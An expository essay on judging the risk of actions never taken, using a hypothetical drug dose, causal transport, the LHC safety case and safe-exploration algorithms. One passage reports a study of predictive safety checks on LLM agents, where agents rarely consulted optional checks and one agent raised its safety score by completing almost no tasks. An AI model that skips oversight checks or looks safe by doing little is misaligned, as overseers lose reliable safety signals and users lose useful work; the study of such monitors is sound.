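The hospital can learn the first factor from anyone who reached concentration c, whatever dose produced it. The second factor describes what 8 mg does to a normal patient's blood. If 8 mg produced the same concentration in every normal patient, the sum would have one term. Real patients vary, so the records must cover the whole range of concentrations that 8 mg might produce. Overlap is still necessary, but in concentrations rather than doses.

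*Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings* (2022) applies the same idea to systems that choose among very many actions. It describes each action by features e, and requires only that any features the target policy might produce for a person x also had some chance of appearing for x under the logging policy. The importance weight becomes p(e|x,π)/p(e|x,π₀). This works if the action has no direct effect, meaning that it affects the reward only through e. In the hospital's case, overlap fails again if x includes a patient's clearance, because no normal patient has ever reached the concentration in question. The hospital has to pool normal patients with slow clearers, so it must also assume that clearance makes no difference to harm once the concentration is known.

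This calculation is consistent with Chen and Darwiche's proof that a graph and data can't determine the effect of a treatment nobody received, because it uses extra information. The hospital has to take the second factor, P(c | 8 mg), from pharmacology, since the records contain no concentrations after 8 mg and a causal graph contains no numbers. If the liver can't keep up with doses above 7 mg, concentration will rise faster than the dose, and 0.13 will be the answer for some dose below 8 mg.

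The hospital must also choose the right measure of concentration. The US Food and Drug Administration notes in its guidance *Pharmacokinetics in Patients with Impaired Renal Function* (2024) that poor kidney function usually doesn't raise the peak concentration after a single dose by much. A patient whose kidneys clear the drug slowly may therefore have the same average concentration on 4 mg as a normal patient on 8 mg, but not the same peak. If the peak causes the harm, the figure of 0.13 is too low.

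Drug regulators rely on this kind of reasoning in the opposite direction. Trials often exclude people with advanced kidney disease, so companies choose doses for them that produce the same drug concentrations as in a group for whom the drug is acceptably safe. In a briefing for its advisers, FDA (2019) called it a "fundamental assumption" that both groups respond alike to the same concentration. It also explained that they might not, because kidney disease can affect other organs and these patients often have further illnesses and take several other drugs. There is little evidence either way, because the trials that could have provided it excluded these patients.

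If slow clearers are more sensitive than other people, a regulator who assumes otherwise will give them too much. The hospital's mistake would be safer, since it would overestimate the harm to normal patients. But it would underestimate that harm if doctors had watched the slow clearers more closely, or had given 4 mg only to the sturdier ones.

Part of the assumption is testable. Slow clearers on 3 mg should have the same concentration as normal patients on 6 mg, so about 10 percent of them should suffer serious harm. A clearly different rate would show that the two groups aren't comparable. The FDA recommends this kind of check, testing whether kidney function predicts the response to a drug in its own right. Agreement at this concentration would be encouraging, but it wouldn't guarantee agreement at twice the concentration of 4 mg.

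### Which differences between populations matter

Suppose another hospital, with different patients, has run a trial of 8 mg, and the first hospital wants to know whether it can use the result. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call an effect transportable if researchers can calculate it for a new population by combining experiments in the old one with only observations of the new one. They start with a causal graph that both populations share and add a marker pointing to every variable whose mechanism might differ between them. Leaving out a marker means claiming that the mechanism is the same in both populations, which needs support.

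Their simplest case is a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York, where people are older. If the cities differ only in age, the effect in each age group carries over and only the proportions change:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

Here z is the age group, do(x) means setting the treatment to x, and the asterisk marks New York. If 8 mg harmed 10 percent of younger trial patients and 25 percent of older ones, and 80 percent of the first hospital's patients are older, the hospital should expect a harm rate of 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.22.

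The same formula can be wrong for another variable. Suppose the researchers recorded language skill instead of age, and skill reflects age but doesn't affect health. If New Yorkers score differently because they learn the language younger, and the two cities have the same mix of ages, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged. If the cities differ in age, it doesn't. The recorded data could look the same in both cases, so the researchers can't choose the formula without knowing why the scores differ.

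Pearl and Bareinboim's third example is close to the dosing problem. The populations differ in how some intermediate variable, such as a biological marker, responds to the treatment. Researchers take the effect at each level of the marker from the first population and the distribution of levels from the second. In general, the first population must have received the same treatment, since the treatment might also act in ways that bypass the marker. The slow clearers never received 8 mg, so the hospital had to assume that dose affects harm only through concentration.

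*Transporting results in an observational epidemiology setting* gives a rule for reading such graphs. A result carries over after reweighting if the measured variables block every path from the differences between the populations to the outcome. If the other hospital's patients tolerate the drug better for a reason nobody recorded, that path stays open and reweighting can't correct for the difference.

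Reports of accidental overdoses raise another problem, because people tend to report the accidents that go badly. Suppose model B is true, and pharmacists report half of the 8 mg errors that cause serious harm but only one in twenty of the rest. Out of 1,000 errors, 130 cause serious harm and lead to 65 reports, while the other 870 lead to about 44. Serious harm then appears in about 60 percent of the reports, which is the rate model A predicts for the drug itself. To correct for this, the hospital needs to know how many errors went unreported.

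### Ruling out an option from someone else's records

Another agent's records are harder to use when it acted on information it didn't write down. Zhang and Bareinboim (2017) study this in *Transfer Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits* for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. In one of their examples, both options succeeded 90 percent of the time in the records, but the earlier agent had chosen each option when conditions favored that option. A learner who can't see those conditions would succeed only 18 percent of the time with the first option and 82 percent with the second. The records would have been identical if both options really did succeed 90 percent of the time for everyone.

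The learner can still calculate bounds on each option's reward. If an option's upper bound is lower than another's lower bound, the learner can drop it without trying it. Plain records like these are never enough for this, because they give only Manski's bounds. An option's upper bound is then at least the share of cases in which the earlier agent did something else. That share includes every case in which the agent chose the rival option, and the rival's lower bound can't be higher than the share of those cases.

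Elimination becomes possible if the earlier agent randomised something that influenced the choice. For example, a clinic might recommend one of two treatments at random and let patients take whichever they like. As long as the recommendation affects health only through the treatment taken, the clinic can calculate bounds for each treatment separately from each recommendation group and keep the tightest. If most patients follow the recommendation, the uncertainty about a treatment comes only from the few who don't.

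Zhang and Bareinboim simulated such a case with 5,000 records from the earlier agent. The options had true average rewards of 0.58 and 0.74, and the bounds on them were 0.48 to 0.61 and 0.70 to 0.83. Since 0.61 is below 0.70, their learners discarded the first option at the start and had zero regret over 5,000 rounds. Two standard algorithms that started from scratch had average regrets of 25.94 and 10.70. Each use of the worse option adds 0.16 to the regret, so they tried it about 162 and 67 times on average. Versions that treated the earlier agent's success rates as the true ones chose the worse option in almost every round.

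In a simulation with plain records, the bounds helped but couldn't rule out any option in advance. One of the new learners had a regret of 0.47, compared with 17.97 for the same algorithm without bounds, so it tried the worse option once or twice instead of about 60 times. That is an excellent result for a website choosing headlines, but if the options are drugs, trying the worse one even once may be too often.

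Bounds are most useful when an option is much worse than the best one. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee show this with two simulations in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*. When the two options differed by 0.3, the learner with bounds settled on the better one almost at once. When they differed by 0.1, the bounds made practically no difference. For dangerous actions, the average may also be the wrong thing to bound. *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) derives similar bounds on the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5 percent. According to the paper, bounds from confounded records are usually loose, and it tightens them by assuming the learner knows how common each hidden condition is.

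In each of these cases, the earlier agent tried the option. If no person has ever taken an action, the only available records may be of natural events.

### The collider and the cosmic rays

Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, some people feared that its collisions might destroy the Earth. They worried, for example, about a microscopic black hole that would swallow the planet, or a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Nobody could safely settle the question by running the machine.

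*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), a report the laboratory commissioned, bases its answer mainly on evidence from cosmic rays. These are particles from space, some of which hit the atmosphere with more energy than any LHC collision releases. The review calculates from the measured rate of these high-energy impacts that more than 3 × 10²² such particles have struck the Earth since it formed. About 10¹⁷ collisions were expected in each of the LHC's two main detectors over its lifetime. Cosmic rays have therefore already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth, and about a billion on the Sun.

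If all these collisions were comparable to the LHC's, applying the 3/n rule to the Earth's record alone would limit the risk from one LHC programme to about 0.00003. But a cosmic ray hits a particle that is nearly at rest, so whatever the collision creates keeps moving at great speed and may pass straight through the planet. In the LHC, two beams meet head-on, so a new particle could be slow enough to stay in the Earth.

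Ellis and colleagues deal with this by considering what happens after a black hole forms, since it can't consume a body unless it stops inside it. Most black holes from such collisions would carry an electric charge, and the Earth and the Sun would have stopped these, however fast they were going. Neutral ones could escape from the Earth but not from white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are far denser and have survived bombardment by cosmic rays. The relevant comparison is between black holes stopped in the Earth and black holes stopped in a star, much as the hospital compared concentrations instead of doses. An earlier report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, used the Moon and interstellar space in the same way for an American collider. The Moon has survived billions of years of cosmic rays hitting its surface, and stars survive even though the clouds that form them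 contain the products of collisions in space.

Theory supports the same conclusion. Physicists expect any microscopic black hole to evaporate almost immediately, although nobody has observed this. The evidence from dense stars is valuable because it would hold even if that expectation were wrong.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, object that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the condition that its argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the soundness of the argument. Then

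P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it does. The risk from a flawed argument alone is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Lowering the report's estimate would hardly change the reader's total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists behind the LHC review, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the reasoning is far greater than that.

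Ord and colleagues support their figure of one in a thousand with evidence on how often careful people make mistakes. By one estimate, journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if every paper received the scrutiny that leading journals give. Hospital staff get about 1 or 2 percent of doses wrong. The designers of a 1954 nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they neglected one ingredient's reactions.

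Ord and colleagues also point to a flaw in the safety case for the American collider, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom identified after the collider had been running for five years. The case relied partly on the Earth's survival, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. When Tegmark and Bostrom allowed for this, using estimates of when planets form, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

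That outcome suggests a weakness in the objection: a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, and most flaws don't make a disaster likely. How much a flaw matters depends on P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed. This is roughly the probability a reasonable person would have given before reading the argument. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has a good estimate of it for the LHC. They calculate that if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance of a flaw is one in 10,000, this probability would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it overconfident to assume it was that low without a further argument. A physicist who found the disaster scenarios far-fetched from the start could reasonably disagree. The LHC has since run for years without harm, but this is little evidence for either side, since even the pessimistic figures made a safe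 run very likely.

Under the formula, an argument with one chance in a thousand of being wrong can lower a probability by at most a factor of a thousand, if its failure would return us to our earlier belief. A second argument can lower it further if it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first. Ord and colleagues count three such arguments for the LHC's safety: black holes should evaporate, stable ones should keep their charge and so stop inside ordinary stars and planets, and dense stars have survived any neutral ones.

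For a common harm, the correction is modest. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its reasoning about concentration fails, in which case it would go back to its original estimate of 0.55. Its estimate for 8 mg becomes 0.95 × 0.13 + 0.05 × 0.55, or about 0.15. For rare deaths, the correction can account for almost all of the estimate. Suppose the same reasoning implies that 8 mg kills one patient in a million, but the risk would be one in a hundred if the reasoning failed. With the same 5 percent chance of failure, the hospital should estimate the risk at about one in 2,000.

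### Simulated crashes and invented scenes

A simulator computes the consequences of its programmed assumptions, any of which can be wrong. If the hospital simulated a million patients on 8 mg, it would count about 130,000 serious injuries using model B and about 600,000 using model A. Neither run would be evidence about the drug. A simulation adds something only if real data support its mechanisms in the dangerous region.

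Driving researchers have some data of this kind from real crashes. They reconstruct a fatal accident from police reports, photographs and physical traces, then simulate it with a different driver in one of the cars. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, did this with fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and about four in five when it replaced the other driver.

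Researchers can check the reconstruction against the real crash up to the moment when the new driver does something different. After that, they rely on a model of the car, which they can test on a track, and on assumptions about what the other people would have done. For example, a motorist might have swerved if the car ahead had braked earlier, but no record can show whether she would have. The cases are also all ones in which human drivers failed, so they can't reveal crashes that only a computer would cause.

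Developers also train generative models on recorded driving and use them to invent scenes that their cars have rarely or never encountered, such as a child running out between parked vans in fog. They can check the model's ordinary scenes against recordings left out of its training. They may have no recordings of the rare scenes, though, and a scene can look convincing even when the cars in it slide the wrong way on ice. If the driving software fails in an invented scene, engineers can check the failure on a track, but they learn less if it succeeds. To estimate a crash rate, they would also need to know how often the scene occurs on real roads, an importance weight that only real data can supply.

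### Learned models of what an action will do

Some agents learn a simulator of their surroundings from experience and use it to predict the result of each possible action before choosing one. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of the risks, describes how a small error could become dangerous. The model loses track of an obstacle and predicts a clear path, the planner takes it, and by the time the sensors detect the obstacle it is too late to stop. A model with good average accuracy can still be unsafe, because the planner will act on exactly those errors that make a dangerous action look safe.

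Causal structure may make these models more reliable for actions they haven't seen. Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, tested this in seven artificial systems whose true workings were known, each with 10 or 20 variables. A planner simulated each action three steps ahead, rejected any that seemed unsafe, and took no action if none remained. One model learned which variables influence each other and a separate mechanism for each variable. The others learned to predict all the variables at once. Every action in training set a single variable, but some test actions set two.

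Madapathi scored unsafe choices on a scale where 0 matches a planner given the true system and 1 matches one that ignores the effects of its actions. On the new two-variable actions in the smaller systems, the causal model scored 0.18 and the best of the other models scored 0.28. In the larger systems, the scores for single actions were 0.41 and 0.53. The advantage depended on having the right variables, and the same kind of model did worse than the other models when it had to construct its own.

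The actions in these tests were new combinations of familiar values, whereas 8 mg is a new value. An earlier version of the study had used values outside the training range and reported a 36-fold improvement in safety. Madapathi withdrew that claim because the model had learned no causal connections, and the task had tested only whether a model could predict that a variable set to some value would have that value. Predicting that a patient given 8 mg has received 8 mg doesn't help to predict the harm.

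Language models can predict consequences without special training, and developers have started to use them to screen the actions of AI agents. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested this in office-style computer work and simulated household tasks. In one experiment, they asked seven models to predict risks in recorded sequences of actions whose outcomes they could check. Many models had high overall accuracy but missed a large share of the risky cases. This is possible because most actions are harmless. If 20 actions in 1,000 are dangerous, a model that labels every action safe is right 98 percent of the time.

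Several models detected a much smaller share of risks beyond the immediate action. A delayed harm also depends on what the agent does next, so a model may miss it if it predicts the agent's later actions wrongly. In both cases the agent gets no warning while it can still choose differently, which matters most when it can't undo the step.

In another experiment, Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested how such predictions affected four agents. When consulting the predictor was optional, agents did so for at most 16 percent of household actions, and one never did. When every action had to pass a check, all four agents followed the safety rules more closely in computer work, scoring 3 to 10 points higher on a 100-point scale. In household work, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose for one agent and fell for the other three. The checks also multiplied the text the models had to process,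 about sixfold in computer work.

Some of the gain had little to do with foresight. For one agent, the researchers replaced the explanations in the warnings with irrelevant text, and its safety score went up. When they reversed the predictions, the score rose to 90 out of 100 while task completion fell from 82 to 14. An agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules, so a safety score is meaningful only alongside a measure of useful work.

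The researchers also ran each proposed action in an isolated copy of the computer system and reported what it did, instead of predicting its effects. Violations still occurred later in the task, because an action that is harmless in itself can make a later harmful one possible. The test also covers only what the copy contains. It can show that a command would delete a database, but not what customers will do after receiving a mistaken email.

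## Testing milder actions near the dangerous one

A hospital can give a patient a dose between 6 and 8 mg and use the result to decide whether to go higher. This is useful because it can't test doses on a copy of the patient, the way engineers can run a command in a copy of a computer system. Computer scientists have turned the idea of testing milder actions first into algorithms for safe exploration, and have worked out the assumptions under which those algorithms are safe.

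The hospital starts from doses it knows are acceptable and sets a limit on harm. It then calculates the highest possible harm at nearby doses, tries only doses where that harm is within the limit, updates its calculation with the results, and repeats. In this example, the limit is 0.15 and the hospital assumes that harm changes by at most L = 0.05 per mg. For now, we also assume that there is no noise, so each test gives the exact rate of harm.

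At a dose d above 6 mg, harm is at most 0.10 + 0.05(d − 6), which reaches 0.15 at 7 mg. The system may therefore give 7 mg, but not 8 mg. If it finds a harm rate of 0.11 at 7 mg, the bound becomes 0.11 + 0.05(d − 7), and it may go up to 7.8 mg. If it finds a rate of 0.12 at 7.8 mg, harm at 8 mg is at most 0.12 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.13, so the system can certify 8 mg before giving it to anyone.

If 7 mg instead shows a rate of 0.145, the next step can be only 0.1 mg, and progress nearly stops. But the test has still narrowed the system's estimate of the harm rate at 8 mg. If harm never falls with dose, that rate must now be between 0.145 and 0.195, whereas before the test it could have been between 0.10 and 0.20.

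### Steps small enough for both models

Setting L at 0.05 rules out model A before the first test. A more cautious hospital could set L at 0.25, just enough to allow for A, but its first step would then be only 0.2 mg. At 6.2 mg the probability of harm is 0.15 under model A and 0.103 under model B, so the dose is within the limit under either model. The result also helps to distinguish the two models, which the low-dose records could never do.

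A higher L requires more testing. If B is true, a system with L = 0.05 needs to test only 7 and 7.7 mg before it can give 8 mg, while a system with L = 0.25 needs to test fourteen intermediate doses. Each step is the remaining margin divided by L, so a higher L makes the steps shorter. Under B, each step at L = 0.25 also uses up 6 percent of the remaining margin, so each step is shorter than the last.

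Each test also needs enough patients. The hospital needs about 500 people at 6.2 mg to tell a rate of 0.15 from one of 0.103 with a 5 percent chance of error either way. If A and B were the only possibilities, that one test would be enough to decide between them, and the system could go straight to 8 mg. A real hospital must allow for a curve that follows B at first and turns upwards later, so it has to keep testing.

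### SafeOpt

Noise makes the steps shorter. If 55 of 500 patients suffer serious harm at 7 mg, the observed rate is 0.11, but the 95 percent confidence interval extends to about 0.137. Starting from that upper limit, the system can raise the dose by only about 0.25 mg instead of 0.8 mg. If it observed the same rate in 50 patients, the interval would extend to nearly 0.20, and the system couldn't raise the dose at all.

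SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, allows for this. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, set it out in full. Let f(x) be some measure of how well action x works, which must never fall below a threshold h. For the hospital, f(x) could be the share of patients who escape serious harm at dose x, with h = 0.85. SafeOpt models f as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves that usually makes nearby points similar. After each test, this model gives every action an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), from which SafeOpt forms the interval

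μ(x) ± βσ(x)

It keeps only the part of this interval that lies inside all the earlier ones, so an action it has certified stays certified. Write ℓ(x) for the lower end and u(x) for the upper. An action x′ joins the safe set if some action x already in the set satisfies

ℓ(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h

where d is the distance between the two actions. This is the dosing rule turned upside down, because f measures safety instead of harm.

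SafeOpt then picks its next test from the safe actions that might be the best and those that would certify new actions if their results were as good as u(x). Among all of these, it picks the action with the widest interval. If β and L are large enough, then with high probability SafeOpt never tries an unsafe action and comes close to the best action it can safely reach. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes the reachable actions as those found by adding every action the rule certifies from the current set, then repeating until there is nothing left to add.

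Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig's *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extended the method to several limits at once, for use in robotics. A hospital could use this version to set separate limits for liver damage and bleeding.

The multiplier β must be large enough to keep the true curve inside the intervals everywhere and after every test. The formulas that guarantee this require a limit on how irregular the curve can be, using a technical measure of irregularity that users can rarely judge. They also tend to give a β so large that the algorithm may not explore at all. Fiedler and colleagues report that every implementation they knew of used a rule of thumb instead, such as setting β to 2 or 3.

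To see whether this matters, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random curves and 10,000 noisy datasets for each. With β = 2, the true curve left the intervals somewhere in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 datasets, though the number varied greatly from curve to curve. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one curve, with a value of L they knew to be large enough, and it tried an unsafe action in 2,862 of the runs. These failures happened because the β required by the safety proof had been replaced with 2. They offer one version of the algorithm that uses a valid β, and another whose safety depends on L instead of the technical limit.

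### A way back

SafeOpt can try any certified action at any time. A robot crossing a landscape can't, because it has to travel through the places in between and may not be able to leave once it arrives. For example, it can stand safely on the flat floor of a crater, but it can't get out if the walls are too steep to climb.

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), Moldovan and Abbeel had already defined safety as the ability to return. A Markov decision process is a model in which each action moves the learner from one state to another. They proved that finding the best exploration policy among all those that are safe in this sense is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly for every large problem. Their algorithm therefore searches only some of the safe policies and may miss the best one.

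Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) combined this idea with SafeOpt in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, enters a new state only if it can certify from its measurements that the state is safe, reach it in one step from the states it already accepts, and return to those states through certified ones, even if the return takes many steps. This rule keeps the robot out of the crater even when it is sure that the floor is flat.

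The guarantee depends on where the learner starts. Let R(ε) be the set of states that the three conditions would eventually admit, starting from the initial safe set, if the learner could measure safety to within ε. With high probability, SafeMDP never visits an unsafe state and ends up accepting every state in R(ε) and none outside R(0). But R(ε) may be tiny. If the learner's first step uses up nearly all its margin, the theorem still holds, but the learner finds out almost nothing about the rest of the world.

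SafeMDP also assumes that the learner knows exactly where each action leads and is unsure only whether the destination is safe. That assumption suits a rover with a map that shows positions but not slopes. For a hospital, the equivalent of a path back is being able to lower a patient's dose from 7 mg to 6 mg without lasting damage, but the hospital also doesn't know whether her body would recover.

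### Faster computation, slower expansion

Computing time for Gaussian processes grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) replaces them with a weighted average of nearby measurements, in an algorithm that otherwise resembles SafeOpt. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) adapts this to a learner that moves across a grid. The algorithm keeps running totals for each square, so processing a new measurement takes the same time however many came before.

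Their method requires a correct L, a known noise level and a safe starting set, but no technical limit on irregularity. The error bound for each square is Lλ plus a noise term, where λ is the radius of the averaging. More data shrink the noise term but not Lλ. If the hospital averaged over doses within 0.5 mg and used L = 0.05, the bound could not fall below 0.025, which is half the hospital's margin at 6 mg.

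Murali and colleagues tested the method on a map of Martian terrain in which about a sixth of the squares were too steep. Exploration took 0.79 seconds and had no safety violations, while a method based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and had one. They also report that their method certified 1,979 states as safe, compared with 674 for the other. But the terrain was a 40-by-40 grid with only 1,600 squares, so 1,979 can't be a count of different squares.

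The new method needs less computation, but it expands its safe set more cautiously and needs more measurements. This suits a rover with a weak computer, which can measure as it drives. It is a poor fit for a hospital, which has plenty of computing power but needs a patient for every measurement.

### Keeping a safe policy in reserve

Other recent algorithms start from a policy the learner already knows to be safe, instead of a set of safe actions. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, let a learner explore as long as it can still fall back on such a policy without exceeding a limit on total harm. Before each action, the learner adds the harm so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm from taking that action and then following the safe policy. If the total is below the limit, it takes the action. Otherwise it switches to the safe policy.

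Suppose a course of treatment allows at most ten points of side effects and a patient has already had four. The system is allowed to give one higher dose if the pessimistic estimate for that dose followed by the usual treatment is five points, but not if it is seven.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this keeps the expected cost within budget in every episode. They also prove that average regret per episode goes to zero, so exploration doesn't cause a long period of poor results. The proofs assume known Lipschitz constants, a known limit on the irregularity of the dynamics, and a fallback policy that is safe under every model the learner considers plausible at the start. In five repetitions on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, the algorithm stayed within its budget throughout training and earned about twice as much reward as the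 fallback policy. The algorithm estimated uncertainty from disagreement among neural networks, so the car's safety also depended on how well that disagreement predicted the networks' errors.

A pessimistic estimate requires the worst case over all plausible models, which is usually impossible to compute. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead draw a finite number of models at random and accept a policy only if it is safe by some margin in all of them. This works if at least one of the sampled models is close to the truth. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being close, about 3,000 samples give a 95 percent chance that at least one is. The margin covers the difference between that model and reality, and it grows with the square of the number of steps in an episode because small errors accumulate.

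Vignola and colleagues also require each policy to visit sufficiently uncertain situations. When no safe policy can meet this requirement, the learner stops exploring. They prove that this happens after a finite number of episodes and that the final policy is nearly the best the learner can safely reach. The number of samples in the theorem can be very large, but their experiments used far fewer. On two simulated balancing tasks, their algorithm never broke the safety limit, while a version that checked only the average model broke it. On a race car, their algorithm improved on its starting policy and stayed within the limit in three repetitions.

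In both algorithms, "safe" means that the expected total cost stays within a budget. Vignola and colleagues measured cost on the race car by the energy lost in collisions, so their budget limits average damage but doesn't rule out a crash. This hardly matters when only a tyre is at risk, but it is a serious problem when someone could die, as a third result shows most clearly.

### Zero violations on average

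In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) prove that, with high probability, their algorithm never violates its constraints during learning. It must be given a baseline policy that is strictly within the limits, along with that policy's exact cost. Before each episode, the algorithm picks at random between the baseline and a new policy, with probabilities that keep the expected cost within the limits.

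Suppose the baseline costs γ, the limit is τ, and the new policy could cost as much as u, where u is greater than τ. If the baseline's probability is ψ, the expected cost is at most ψγ + (1 − ψ)u. Setting this equal to τ gives

ψ = (u − τ) / (u − γ)

For the hospital, γ is 0.10 and τ is 0.15. If the hospital knows nothing about 8 mg, u is 1 and ψ is about 0.944. It can therefore give 8 mg to about 56 of every 1,000 patients without violating the constraint. If model A is true, about 33 of those 56 will suffer serious harm, but the rate of serious harm over all 1,000 patients will be about 0.128, which is below the limit. The algorithm of Li and colleagues starts this way, using random actions as the new policy.

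This may be acceptable if the harm is a few days of nausea. But it doesn't protect the patient who gets 8 mg, and it is poorly suited to avoiding a catastrophe.

The slack also affects how fast the algorithm learns. After T episodes, the gap between its reward and the best safe policy's has an upper bound proportional to 1/(slack² × √T). Halving the slack makes this bound four times as large, so the algorithm needs sixteen times as many episodes to reach the same bound. A learner that knows a safe baseline but not its cost can first run the baseline to estimate the cost. If the learner knows no safe baseline, Li and colleagues guarantee only that the total violation stays below a constant.

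### Losses without a limit

The formula for ψ works because u is finite. If losses could be arbitrarily large, ψ would have to be 1 and the learner could never try anything new. Liaw and Plaut observe that guarantees of zero violation generally depend on bounded violations and known slack. They assume neither in their own problem, in which a program must either run a routine with unlimited possible losses or abstain.

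Each situation the program encounters is a point x with n characteristics, and its distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. The routine works at the origin, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, so the possible loss grows as situations become less familiar.

The first theorem concerns a program that always runs the routine in the first round. Suppose the reward at x is 1 − L‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the distance from the origin. The program's expected loss is then L times the average distance, minus 1, which is infinite if the average distance is infinite. For example, let the distance be 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average, and there are infinitely many. The expected loss is still infinite if the program waits a few rounds first, or runs the routine only with some fixed probability.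 Many standard algorithms begin by trying every option once, so they would fail here. However, the theorem applies only if such extreme situations are fairly common, so it wouldn't apply to a hospital whose patients differ only within ordinary limits.

The other theorem shows the limits of caution by making the problem of the two indistinguishable worlds precise. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, L is 1, and every situation is at distance 1,000. Each time the routine runs, it earns 1 in the good world and loses 999 in the bad one. A program that ever runs the routine has a regret of at least 999 in the bad world, and one that never does has a regret of 1,000 in the good world. If the two worlds are equally likely, every program has an expected regret of at least 499.5, or about half a unit per round. The same holds over more rounds if the distance grows with the number of rounds, so the average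 regret never approaches zero.

Between these extremes, caution can succeed. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a trusted region around the origin with radius ln T, where T is the number of rounds, and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cubes and keeps an average of the rewards in each. In a given cube, it runs the routine until the data show that the routine does harm there, and from then on it abstains. If situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the expected regret is at most of the order

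(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T)

where σ measures the noise. The last term is the reward the program may forgo by abstaining in unfamiliar situations. For any fixed distribution, that probability goes to zero as the region grows, so the average regret goes to zero too.

The first term shrinks much more slowly per round when there are more characteristics. If we ignore the logarithms and constants, reducing it to 0.1 per round takes 1,000 rounds with one characteristic and ten billion with eight. With the logarithms included, the first term exceeds T for about the first 25 million rounds, even with one characteristic and all constants equal to 1. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that their bound can be close to linear and is most useful when there are few characteristics.

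Their algorithm also takes more risk than SafeOpt, which tries an action only after certifying it as safe. Theirs runs the routine anywhere in the trusted region until it has evidence of harm. The region limits each loss to roughly L ln T, which is 14L for a million rounds and 28L for a trillion. A longer run therefore allows larger single losses, because there is more time to make up for them. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable for every T, so it contains no catastrophes in the strict sense. The algorithm also doesn't enlarge its trusted region when the routine does well near the edge, an improvement they leave for future work.

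A hospital might abstain by leaving the patient on her current dose. In the theorems, abstaining is a safe default with a value of exactly 0, but a patient who is still ill after 6 mg may get worse while she waits.

### When the smoothness assumption is wrong

All the step-by-step methods need some assumption that connects tested actions with untested ones. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) argue in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* that this is unavoidable. Once a learner has expanded its safe zone as far as its present model allows, it can go further only by ruling out some dangerous result of an action outside the zone. But all its data come from inside, and without some form of continuity it can't learn anything from them about what happens outside.

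With continuity, a larger zone provides better data, which allow a still larger zone, until both stop changing. Yang and colleagues call this end point an equilibrium. On standard control tasks, their algorithm reached it in a few rounds without violating a constraint. The final zone may not include everything that is safe, because the learner may still be uncertain about everything beyond its edge.

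They advise choosing an L at least as large as the true one. If L is too small, the learner can judge a test safe when it isn't. If model A is true and the hospital uses L = 0.05, its first test at 7 mg has a 0.35 probability of seriously harming each patient, more than twice the limit. After ten patients, the hospital would expect one injury but would probably see three or four, and it could discover that L was wrong only from those injuries.

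*Transductive Active Learning* (2024) notes that a worst-case L chosen in advance is typically so large that it prevents the safe set from expanding. Fiedler and colleagues point out that estimating L from data does not solve this problem when every violation counts, because the tests needed for the estimate would already have to be safe.

### Gaps and sudden thresholds

Even with the right L, a learner can't get past a range of unsafe actions to safe ones on the far side, because whenever the rule certifies an action at some distance from a tested one, it also certifies everything closer. An antibiotic may have such a range. A very low dose does little and a high one may cure the infection, but a dose in between can leave resistant bacteria alive. A system that worked up from low doses would stop at the unsafe range and never learn that the high dose was safe.

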